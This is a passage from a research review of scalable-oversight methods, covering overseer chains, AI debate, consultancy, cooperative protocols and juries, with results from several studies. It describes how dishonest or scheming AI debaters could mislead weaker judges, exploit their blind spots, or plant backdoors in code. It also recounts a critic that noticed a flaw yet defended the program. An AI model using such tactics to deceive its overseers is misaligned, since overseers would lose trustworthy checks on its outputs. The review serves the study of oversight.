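A breakdown of the results helps explain this. The Qwen model was right 55.5% of the time when it compared a right answer with a wrong one, but only 1.1% of the time when both answers were wrong. Google's Gemma 2 model found the right answer in 13.6% of such cases at the first level, but in 2.7% of cases with two wrong inputs at the third. Additional levels therefore made Gemma 2 more likely to accept a shared mistake. These models are small and well behind today's, so current models may be better critics. But the same problem could arise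 whenever every level uses copies of one model, whereas each new person in the first experiment could bring different knowledge.

### Chains of overseers

A chain of oversight can instead use a more capable model at each step. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed.

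They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. If the overseer has a rating of *G* in some game and the system it oversees has a rating of *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal ratings give it a 50% chance. If the other side is 400 points ahead, its chance is about 9%.

Every model received one rating as overseer and another as the overseen system, based on its results against the other models. Engels and colleagues compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once it played perfectly. Ratings in a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

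They then used four games that stand in for oversight. In Debate, the judge was the overseer and the debaters were the overseen systems. The success rates below are for a system 400 points above its first overseer in general rating, with the best number of steps in the chain:

| Game | Overseer's rating as models improve | Overseen system's rating as models improve | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
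| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate did best mainly because its judge chooses between two answers and would be right half the time by guessing. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins. As the gap widens, success keeps falling in those games but levels off near 50% in Debate. A rate of 51.7% therefore suggests that Debate provides almost no useful oversight at this gap, and it doesn't show that Debate works better than the other games.

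The debaters' flat rating is more encouraging, although it partly follows from the game's design, because their gains largely cancel out when both improve. A more capable judge did better on three of the four question sets, but its rating hardly changed on the fourth.

In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the overseen system more than the overseer, which is the worst pattern for oversight. However, stronger overseen models won more often because more of their altered programs worked. Their working programs were no more likely to deceive the overseer than those of weaker models.

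A chain succeeds only if every step does, so Engels and colleagues multiply the chances of winning each step. Whether a chain helps depends on how much the game favours the overseer. Suppose it favours the overseer by 400 points when both sides are equally capable, and each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating in the game. The target is 1,200 points more capable than the first overseer. In a single step, the overseer is 800 points behind and wins about 1% of the time. With six steps of 200 points, each overseer is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 19% of the time. With twelve steps, that drops to 14% because there are more chances to fail.

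If the game does not favour the overseer, splitting oversight into a chain of steps makes it less likely to succeed. With a gap of 400 Elo points between the overseer and the system it oversees, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6% of the time. Engels and colleagues proved that one step is best when both sides gain equally from general ability and the game favours neither side at equal ability.

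These estimates depend on straight lines fitted to results from models from early 2025 or before, which researchers had told to act as adversaries. Each game tested only one step, and winning it falls far short of showing that a model is fit to oversee the next. Multiplying the chances of success at each step assumes that the steps are independent. If an early overseer approves a model with a hidden flaw, that model may later approve others with the same flaw. A later overseer might also catch an earlier mistake, which would make the real chance of success higher than the product.

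## Weaker AI models as judges of visible answers

A chain of AI overseers works only if a weaker model can judge a stronger one. Researchers have tested a single step of such a chain in visible-answer settings. The critic in these settings has to point out something the judge could have found but missed, because it can't help just by quoting a text the judge hasn't read.

### Why models stand in for people

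AI judges are faster and cheaper than human judges. A 2024 debate study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind took about five million model calls, which would have been impractical with people. Researchers can also vary the gap in ability between judge and critic by giving the same debates to a weak judge and then to a stronger one, to see how much the critic's help depends on that gap.

These experiments can show whether criticism from a strong model is useful to a weaker one, but not whether people would use it in the same way. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues described earlier, for example, the three smallest AI judges mostly favoured whichever argument came first. Kenton and colleagues add that developers train models mainly to answer questions directly, so judging a debate is a less familiar task, which could make debate look worse than it is. They also note that models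 are trained to be honest, so an AI that has to defend a wrong answer may do it badly, which could make debate look better than it is.

### Mixed results in 2024

Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions, each with two possible answers, from each of nine sets. Three sets were reading tasks with a hidden source. Five were visible-answer tasks in general knowledge, common misconceptions, formal logic, graduate-level science and school mathematics. The ninth combined text and images, which the judge could also see. The models, all long outdated now, were Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters and consultants and four models of varying strength as the judges.

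Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the tasks, but the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The harder test was whether debate beat a judge who simply answered the question alone. On the five visible-answer text tasks, it mostly didn't:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
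| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. Those rows suggest a small benefit or none.

Debate looks better when the AI chooses its own answer. On the visible-answer text tasks, the AI chose correctly 84% of the time. Judges who heard only a consultant were about as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. In debate, they caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. Because right answers were about five times as common, each percentage point of accuracy lost on them cancelled out about five points gained on wrong ones. The strongest judge was therefore about as accurate overall with debate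 as with consultancy, and weaker judges were less accurate with debate.

An analysis of 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong suggests why the debaters' arguments did not help it. Twelve were about formal logic, and the judge made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not use it. The other 12 were about common misconceptions, and in half of them the question was ambiguous enough for the dishonest side to reinterpret it.

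### Five pairings of debater and judge

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues published a test with much stronger models. The proposer wrote its own answer, and the critic, a copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model from the same family judged whether the answer was right. The test also used a fairer baseline, open consultancy.

There were two kinds of task. In 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, a program was right if it passed hidden tests. In 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a model had to work out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and then produce the exact grid that the rule gives for a new input. The scores below are macro-F1, and the differences are in percentage points:

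| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 0.766 | 0.906 | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Grids | 0.615 | 0.773 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 |

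The first three gains are statistically significant. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, and Elasky and colleagues treat that figure as the more reliable estimate. For the last two pairings, the experiment could rule out only gains larger than about three to five points.

Where debate beat consultancy, it did so mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. The larger Qwen proposer was wrong on about 26% of the problems. Its judge accepted about 61% of those wrong answers with consultancy and about 33% with debate. The judge rejected right answers about equally often in both.

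The Opus judge followed a different pattern. When it saw only the answer, it rejected about a third of the right ones, probably because it could solve only 29% of the puzzles itself. Adding one critique almost eliminated those errors, but the judge also accepted wrong answers more often, by 8.5 percentage points. Compared with a judge working alone, the critic therefore helped mostly by getting right answers accepted. That is less valuable in training if, as Elasky and colleagues argue, accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

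### The critic has to be better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic has a usable advantage. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of treating it as testimony to summarise.

The first condition matches the results. The critics' scores in this table follow from the rates of right and wrong verdicts that Elasky and colleagues published:

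| Judge | Judge with answer only | Critic | Judge with answer and one critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first three critics were much better than their judges, and the judges improved to about the critics' level. The last two critics gave their judges little or no help.

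All five critics were better at verifying answers than at solving problems. They solved 60–74% of the problems but classified 76–91% of the answers correctly. This gap did not predict which pairings would benefit from a critic, because it compares the critic with itself rather than with the judge. The gpt-oss critic, for example, solved 68% of the problems and classified about 80% of the answers correctly, but its judge was already right 83% of the time when it saw only the answers.

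The comparison is also easier to pass than it sounds. A critic that approved every answer would be right exactly as often as the proposer, so a critic that verifies better than the proposer solves has only done better than approving everything.

### Whether the judge checks the objection

To test the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' correct verdicts. A verdict counted as checked if the judge had done its own work, for example by tracing the program on an input, building a counterexample or rederiving the rule.

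| Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

In the two pairings where debate failed, the judge checked much less often with a critic than without one. For gpt-oss, the rate of checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. These judges tended to restate what the debaters had said.

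This is weaker evidence for the second condition than it appears. Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the experiment cannot show whether the judge's checking matters separately. The gpt-oss judge also scored about the same with and without a critic, even though it checked far less often. If its critic added nothing useful, more checking might not have helped. No person has confirmed Claude Opus's reviews, and some of those reviews were of another Opus model's verdicts.

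Tracing a program step by step also did not reliably protect a judge from a mistaken critic. The judge in the larger Qwen pairing checked 98% of the reviewed verdicts in full debates, but its recall nearly halved when the critic was wrong, as described in the opening section. Both findings can be true because the 98% covers only correct verdicts.

### One exchange in detail

The paper's appendix contains three full transcripts. In one, the larger Qwen proposer had to write a program that builds a tree with a given number of nodes. A node's size counts the node itself and all the nodes below it, and the sizes must add up to a given total. If no such tree exists, the program should print "No".

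With three nodes, a chain has sizes 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6. A tree with two nodes directly below the first has sizes 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5. These are the only two shapes, so totals of 3 and 4 are impossible. In general, the smallest possible total for *n* nodes is 2*n* − 1. The proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*, so it would wrongly accept 3 and 4 for three nodes.

1. The critic traced the program on five inputs and approved it. One input asked for two nodes with a total of 2, which is impossible because the only tree with two nodes has a total of 3. The critic wrongly listed "Yes" as the expected output.
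2. While preparing its first speech, the critic worked out the correct minimum and noticed that the program might fail. It then cited an instruction not to change its position and argued that the program was correct.
3. The proposer mentioned the input with two nodes and a total of 2, but told the judge to disregard such "hypothetical boundary inputs".
4. The judge ran through the program with three nodes and a total of 3. The program would print "Yes" and give a tree with a total of 5. The judge ruled that both the proposer and the critic were wrong.

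In this case, the critic endorsed a wrong answer and the judge overruled it, although Elasky and colleagues present it as a case in which the critic supplied an objection for the judge to check. The exchange may still have helped, since the same judge accepted the program when shown nothing else, and the debaters' remarks could have drawn its attention to small totals. But the format also stopped a critic from reporting the flaw it had found.

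The other two transcripts do not fit the paper's commentary either. In a grid puzzle, the critic suspected that the proposer had just copied the input into one corner, but then the critic dropped the suspicion and approved the wrong grid. The judge found the problem on its own. The third transcript is supposed to show the gpt-oss judge ignoring a correct counterexample, but the program handled that input correctly and the critic had misdescribed the code. The program did fail the hidden tests, though not because of anything the critic named. These examples give little support to the proposed explanation, although the statistical results don't depend on them.

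### More text, better judges and rebuttals

Debate gives the judge more material than consultancy does, so Elasky and colleagues tested whether extra computation alone could explain debate's gains. They added a second consultant, which independently wrote and defended its own answer. The judge's macro-F1 rose by an insignificant 0.021 in the larger Qwen pairing, far less than with debate, and fell by 0.056 in the smaller one. They ran this control only on programs, and it gave the judge a second solution, so it doesn't show what would happen if the judge spent the extra computation checking the original answer.

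A better judge did reduce the need for a critic. In the larger Qwen pairing, the researchers replaced the judge with the same model that played the debaters. They also tried a simpler prompt without the instructions to work through an example, distrust the proposer's defence and demand a concrete failing input:

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 |
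| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 (not significant) |

Scores with debate hardly changed, and the difference shrank because consultancy scores improved. Part of the original 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that made the smaller judge worse when it had no critic. In some cases, that prompt seems to have led the judge to invent bugs. In one debate, both debaters correctly said a program worked, but the judge rejected it because of an error that the preceding line of code explicitly prevented. However, the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores.

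Further argument after the first critique did not measurably improve the verdicts. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94–99% of cases. With the smallest judge, the later speeches turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but its macro-F1 did not improve. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three. With the Opus models, a single critique cost about $0.76 per puzzle, compared with $1.55 for a full debate, not counting the original answer. These debaters had not been trained to win, though, and rebuttals may matter more when debaters are, as discussed in the section on training.

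### Objections to the experiment

A commenter on the researchers' companion post raised two objections. The first was that macro-F1 can reward debate just for making the judge say yes less often. Besides the checks described in the opening section, Elasky and colleagues published the differences in plain accuracy. Debate beat consultancy by 7.6 percentage points for the larger Qwen pairing, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus. These gains are smaller than the macro-F1 gains but still significant, so the choice of measure does not explain the result.

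The second objection was that this is not really debate, because the critic decides whether to agree. The exchange is more like an elaborate way of grading answers than a contest. The commenter argued that researchers working on scalable oversight need to know what happens when the AIs are adversaries. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their version is not adversarial. They had let the critic choose its side to make the comparison with open consultancy fair, and they planned to train models on both kinds of debate.

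They proposed a reward rule for the cooperative kind. When the proposer and critic disagree, one wins and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong, and neither gains if they are right. With a perfect judge, a critic would do best under this rule by objecting to wrong answers and approving right ones. The critic could still gain from a spurious critique if the judge is flawed, and the experiment does not test whether it would learn to make such critiques.

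Open consultancy can also be a flattering baseline, because a proposer's defence sometimes makes the judge worse. Elasky and colleagues later added mathematics problems, where this happened in all three pairings:

| Judge, on mathematics | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

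The gpt-oss pairing, which had not benefited on programs, now did better with debate than with consultancy. But its judge did just as well when it saw only the answer, so debate had only avoided the harm that the proposer's speeches caused in consultancy. On the programs and puzzles where debate helped, judges also scored 15 to 19 points higher with debate than with the answer alone.

Five pairings are too few to establish when debate helps. A measure unrelated to whether debate helps would still have a one-in-ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two. Elasky and colleagues also looked at several possible predictors, which makes a chance match more likely. They call their explanation a hypothesis and acknowledge that they cannot fully separate it from general capability, since debate helped the most capable pairings.

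### Models that make the same mistakes

Even the useful critics missed many errors. The Gemini critic approved 22% of the proposer's wrong answers, the larger Qwen critic 27% and the Opus critic 51%. In the reviewed samples, the critic had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem in at least 85% of these approvals. In each pairing, the critic and proposer were the same model, so they may have misunderstood the problem in the same way.

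A critic's accuracy alone does not show how many of a proposer's errors it will catch. Suppose a proposer gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, and each critic catches exactly the errors it would not have made itself. A critic that would also get 30 wrong, but only 15 of the same questions, catches 15 errors. A more accurate critic that would get only 25 wrong, all among the proposer's 30, catches five. The first critic will also object to 15 right answers, so the judge has to be good enough to reject those objections.

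Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent and evenly spread over the wrong options, they would give the same answer 65.3% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3). If they instead agree on 80% of the questions, the similarity measure is about 0.42. It is 0 for models with independent errors and 1 for models with identical answers. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.

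Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models on two broad tests. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, so that copies and closely related models would not distort the result. More capable models made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

Nine AI judges marked answers by 39 models without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). A judge that resembles the proposer may therefore be too lenient even before it sees a critique.

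The study did not test critics. It covers models from 2024 and earlier, measures similarity mostly with multiple-choice questions, and shows correlation, not causation. A model can also find errors in its own work, because checking an answer is a different task from producing it. The larger Qwen critic did so for 73% of the wrong programs. But if the trend has continued, critics will have less to add as models improve. In Young's formula, the knowledge that only one of the two models has would shrink.

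One remedy, which another commenter suggested to Elasky and colleagues, is to take the critic from a different developer. The commenter noted that models from one family might understand each other's arguments better but also share blind spots. The researchers thought the blind spots would probably matter more and said they would test this. Changing developers may help less with more capable models, because the similarity Goel's team measured was between models from different developers.

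## Comparisons of debate formats

Researchers can vary a debate by using a critic from a different developer, or by keeping the same models and changing the rules. Few studies of rule changes vary only one rule at a time, so some of their results have more than one possible explanation.

### Assigned or chosen sides

Experimenters usually tell each AI which answer to defend, because it seems unsafe to let an AI that might be scheming choose. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argued that letting the AI choose can work if training rewards it for being as convincing as possible. During training, the AI picks an answer and justifies it, and a weaker judge scores how convincing the justification is. After training, the user asks the AI to pick an answer and accepts that answer without consulting the judge.

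Suppose the best case for the right answer would make the judge 90% confident in it, and the best case for the wrong answer would make the judge 80% confident in that one. A consultant assigned a side at random convinces the judge of whichever answer it defends, so the judge is right half the time. A consultant that chooses its side gets more reward for defending the right answer, even if it is inclined to deceive. But if both cases are equally convincing, a scheming AI can defend the wrong answer every time without losing any reward.

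Roger also argued that open consultancy can beat debate when the AI cannot predict how the judge will react. Suppose the case for the right answer is more convincing on average, but only by a fifth of the standard deviation in the judge's reactions to each case. A judge who compares the two cases in a debate will find the right one more convincing only about 56% of the time. In open consultancy, an AI that cannot foresee the judge's reactions does best by always arguing for the right answer. This assumes that hearing the two cases together doesn't change how convincing either one is, which Roger calls somewhat unrealistic.

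Choosing a side also lets the AI reason before it commits. If a question depends on a long calculation, a consultant that chooses its side can do the calculation first. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to do it openly, because the result may favour the opponent.

A commenter on the post challenged the proposal's central assumption, objecting that the truth may have no advantage when nobody replies. The commenter could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either one alone. In debate, the judge has to choose between them, and each side can attack the other's argument. Roger supports the proposal with evidence from the reading experiment by Khan's team, in which consultants were much more convincing when they defended the right answer. But those consultants could quote from a story that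 supported the right answer, and many questions offer no such evidence.

The judge must also ignore that the AI chose its side. If the judge learns that the AI usually chooses correctly and gives it full marks every time, training no longer rewards better choices. Roger recommends scoring each justification as if the AI had been assigned its side.

Roger gave a 70% chance that open consultancy would beat debate on the QuALITY reading questions if researchers trained the consultant with reinforcement learning. The open consultancy experiments by Elasky and colleagues and by Kenton, Goodman and Shah don't test this prediction, because their consultants weren't trained this way and a judge still gave the verdict.

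### Arguing against one's own beliefs

An AI that defends a wrong answer is not lying if it believes the answer is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, therefore measured what models believed before they debated. The questions were mostly moral, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The team asked four models each question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, judged the debates.

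Before some debates, models read a description of a judge who would disagree with their beliefs, then chose which side to defend. They often chose the side the judge would favour. Without a description, they rarely chose a side they didn't believe.

All four models won more often when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge chose the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whichever models were debating. If the judge shared most of the debaters' moral views, the debaters would win more often when defending those views, even if their arguments were no better. These questions also have no agreed answers, so the experiment cannot show whether debate led the judge to the truth.

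GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model and rated those against the model's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. This is also evidence against the idea that models argue badly for positions they reject.

### Speaking second

In a sequential debate, the second speaker can answer the first speaker's latest argument, and their own last argument goes unanswered. In a simultaneous debate, both sides write each round without seeing what the other is writing. Carro and colleagues ran both kinds, and in five of the six model pairings, the second speaker won sequential debates far more often than chance would explain.

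Part of the second speaker's advantage may come from how the sides were chosen. The first speaker picked a side to please the described judge, so the second speaker was often left with the side that the first speaker actually believed. The actual judge was instructed to be objective and did not play the described judge. If it shared the models' usual views, the second speaker would often have had the easier side. The team had each model speak both first and second, but this does not separate the effect of speaking second from the effect of defending the more popular view.

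Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no significant difference between the two formats on 100 school mathematics problems. Speaking order may matter less when a judge can check the reasoning, but the two experiments also used different models and scores. Experimenters can avoid the effects of speaking order by using simultaneous rounds and showing the judge each debate in both orders. The next section covers whether the last speaker has an advantage in training.

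### A few fact-checks

In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, Marcellino found that letting judges check a few facts made them less accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy relative to its rival's.

Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated each question three times, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge could not read the description. It could only ask an oracle, another copy of the same model, whether the text supported particular claims. The oracle could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The judge was either the same 70B model or a much smaller 8B one. The dishonest debater won this often:

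| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Marcellino read the debates that judges decided correctly without checks but incorrectly with them. About 60% of the 70B judge's new errors came from misleading answers by the oracle. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a group had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether there was a dispute. The oracle answered "no", which made a mostly true claim look false.

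About 80% of the 8B judge's new errors occurred because the judge checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater more. For example, a debater who wrongly argues that a blockade weakened a country might truthfully say that its rival still controlled the mountain passes. Confirming that fact does not settle which economy gained more.

The evidence that questions do harm is strong for the 70B judge, which got about 6 of 318 debates wrong with no questions and about 28 wrong with one. For the 8B judge, chance could explain the increases in errors with one and five questions. The 20-question test covered only 39 debates, so the perfect score does not show that 20 questions are better than none.

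The debates were also unusually easy to judge. A judge that knew nothing about the fictional worlds was right 98% of the time without checking anything, so checks could improve its accuracy only slightly but could reduce it a lot. Checking might be more valuable against more skilful liars.

The result is consistent with the proofs about cross-examination, which assume that the critic chooses what to check, the check is always accurate and its result decides who wins. Here, the judge chose the claim to check, the oracle's answer sometimes misled it, and the judge had to decide how much the answer mattered.

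### Cooperation instead of competition

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the contest with a joint search for the answer. Their protocol, Disagreement Resolution, borrows from mediation between people:

1. Two models, called consultants, answer a question independently. The protocol begins only if they disagree.
2. Each reads the other's reasoning, lists every point of conflict and decides who has the stronger argument on each.
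3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and reports how confident it is.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, for up to five turns.
5. A weaker judge reads their final positions and gives a verdict.

The aim is to find the crux, a single premise or step that explains the disagreement. In one of the paper's examples, the puzzle is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once. One model proposed 3 × 7 + 3, and the other proposed (3 + 3/7) × 7. Both expressions equal 24, but the first leaves out a 7, so the crux is whether each expression uses all four numbers.

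Free-form debate has no rule that requires debaters to find such a point. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the format's weaknesses in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

Jiang and colleagues tested their protocol on difficult multiple-choice questions from three sets, keeping only those on which exactly one consultant was initially right. In debate, both models had to defend their first answers for five rounds. In double consultancy, each model argued for its own answer without seeing the other's arguments. The results are averages over two judges, GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Gemma-3-4B, and the three sets:

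| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Cooperation beat debate by 12.9 percentage points overall, but debate was a weak baseline. Judges scored 49.2% with it, about what they would get by choosing between the two models' answers at random. With the first pair, judges did better after reading two independent cases than after reading either a debate or the result of cooperation. Accepting the stronger consultant's first answer would also have beaten cooperation on average, although a user may not know which consultant is stronger.

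To remove that advantage, the researchers balanced the questions so that each consultant was initially right about half the time. Accuracy then averaged about 59% with cooperation and 42% with debate across the same 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets. Always trusting one consultant would have scored about 50%, so cooperation moved the models somewhat towards the truth.

The judge contributed very little because the consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method's accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on how often the consultants agree on the right answer. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap". Cooperation helped only the weakest judges. With the first pair of consultants, the two stronger judges did about three percentage points better under debate than under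 cooperation.

### If one participant does not cooperate

Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants follow instructions and reason reliably. They write that a dishonest model would be a similar problem for debate. But cooperation may be more vulnerable to dishonesty. In debate, an opponent keeps arguing for the other answer, so the judge still hears the objection. In Disagreement Resolution, a dishonest consultant only has to persuade its partner, because the judge will almost certainly accept whatever the two consultants agree on.

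In the published figures, when GPT-4o and its partner disagreed, GPT-4o gave up a right answer in 86% of turns and a wrong one in 87%. It therefore switched almost regardless of who was right, which suggests that a stubborn partner could easily have exploited it. Kimi K2 switched less often, giving up a right answer in 27% of turns and a wrong one in 48%.

The researchers varied how persuasive or agreeable a consultant was, and accuracy on one question set stayed between about 67% and 71%. But they didn't instruct any of these consultants to cause a wrong answer, so the test provides little evidence about deceptive consultants.

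The paper's theorem doesn't settle the matter either. It predicts that cooperation will beat debate when the judge is weak and the consultants' confidence is well calibrated, meaning it matches how often they are right. Let *β* be the average squared difference between a consultant's stated confidence in the right answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the consultant chose that answer and 0 if not. The proof guarantees that both consultants end with the right answer at least 1 − 8*β* of the time, which is useful only if *β* is below 0.125. The paper's figures put the average error in confidence, over all turns, at 0.24 to 0.27 for each of the four models, which is too high for the theorem to guarantee anything.

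### Juries

Adding judges is another way to protect against a deceptive debater. Voudouris's *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* argues that debaters can steer a debate towards a judge's blind spots, and proposes a jury of people as a partial remedy. Suppose one juror trusts any argument that contains statistics, another trusts appeals to authority and a third trusts vivid examples. A misleading statistic would then persuade only the first, and the other two could outvote that juror. The jury wouldn't help if all three trusted statistics too much.

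The classic argument for juries, the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, assumes that jurors make mistakes independently. If each of 11 jurors is right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 92% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time on some questions, their majority is right about 25% of the time on those questions. A debater that can steer the argument will look for questions that each juror is more likely to get wrong than right, which is why Voudouris warns that a jury can amplify errors its members share.

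*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much shared errors weaken a panel of AI judges. If *K* judges each err with probability *ε* and the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the variance of their average error is

*ε*(1 − *ε*)(1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*)/*K*.

If nine judges make independent errors, the average of their judgments has a ninth of the variance of a single judge's. If the correlation between their errors, *ρ*, is 0.44, the average has about half the variance, the same as with only two independent judges. The best three-model jury in *SLMJury* was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the best judge did better than the whole panel. Panels of people did better in the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues described earlier.

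Jurors from different backgrounds may still make the same mistakes. An organiser could instead test candidates on questions with known answers and choose people whose mistakes rarely coincide. But a debater may find a weakness that those questions missed, or use a different misleading argument for each juror.

Using a jury also changes what a debate is meant to predict, which is the result of examining the full argument tree. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats decisions such as how to train the judges as part of that examination. Choosing a jury would be part of it too, so an honest debate would reproduce any bias that the jurors share.

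### Scoring formats fairly

Judge accuracy is a poor way to compare these formats, for the reasons given in the opening section. For example, Disagreement Resolution resembles OpenTrust, the hypothetical protocol in which the judge always believes the AI.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call their alternative the agent score difference. The experimenter runs the protocol once with the AI defending the right answer and once with it defending a wrong one. Let *p* be the judge's probability for the right answer in the first run, and *q* its probability for the wrong answer in the second. The score is then

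log *p* − log *q*.

If the judge believes the honest AI with probability 0.8 and the dishonest one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero, however accurate it is, because the judge would fully believe either answer. A positive score also means the right answer is more convincing, which Roger's open consultancy requires on each question.

In a small trial with 100 school mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini was the judge and the AIs were stronger models, some with calculators. To avoid infinite values, the researchers reported a different version of the score, which by their formula is twice the difference between *p* and *q*. Converted back into that difference, the averages were:

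| Protocol | Advantage for the truth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 68–71 |
| Judge alone | 62 |
| One argument, no questions | 61 |
| Consultancy, judge asks questions | 14–18 |

Debate did best, but the truth had most of its advantage even when the judge worked alone. Letting the judge question a single AI greatly reduced that advantage, apparently because the AI could use the conversation to mislead the judge. This is another reason to doubt comparisons that use consultancy as the only baseline. Longer debates brought no significant gain, much as Elasky and colleagues found when they removed rebuttals. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that the original theory predicts a benefit from extra rounds only on harder problems.

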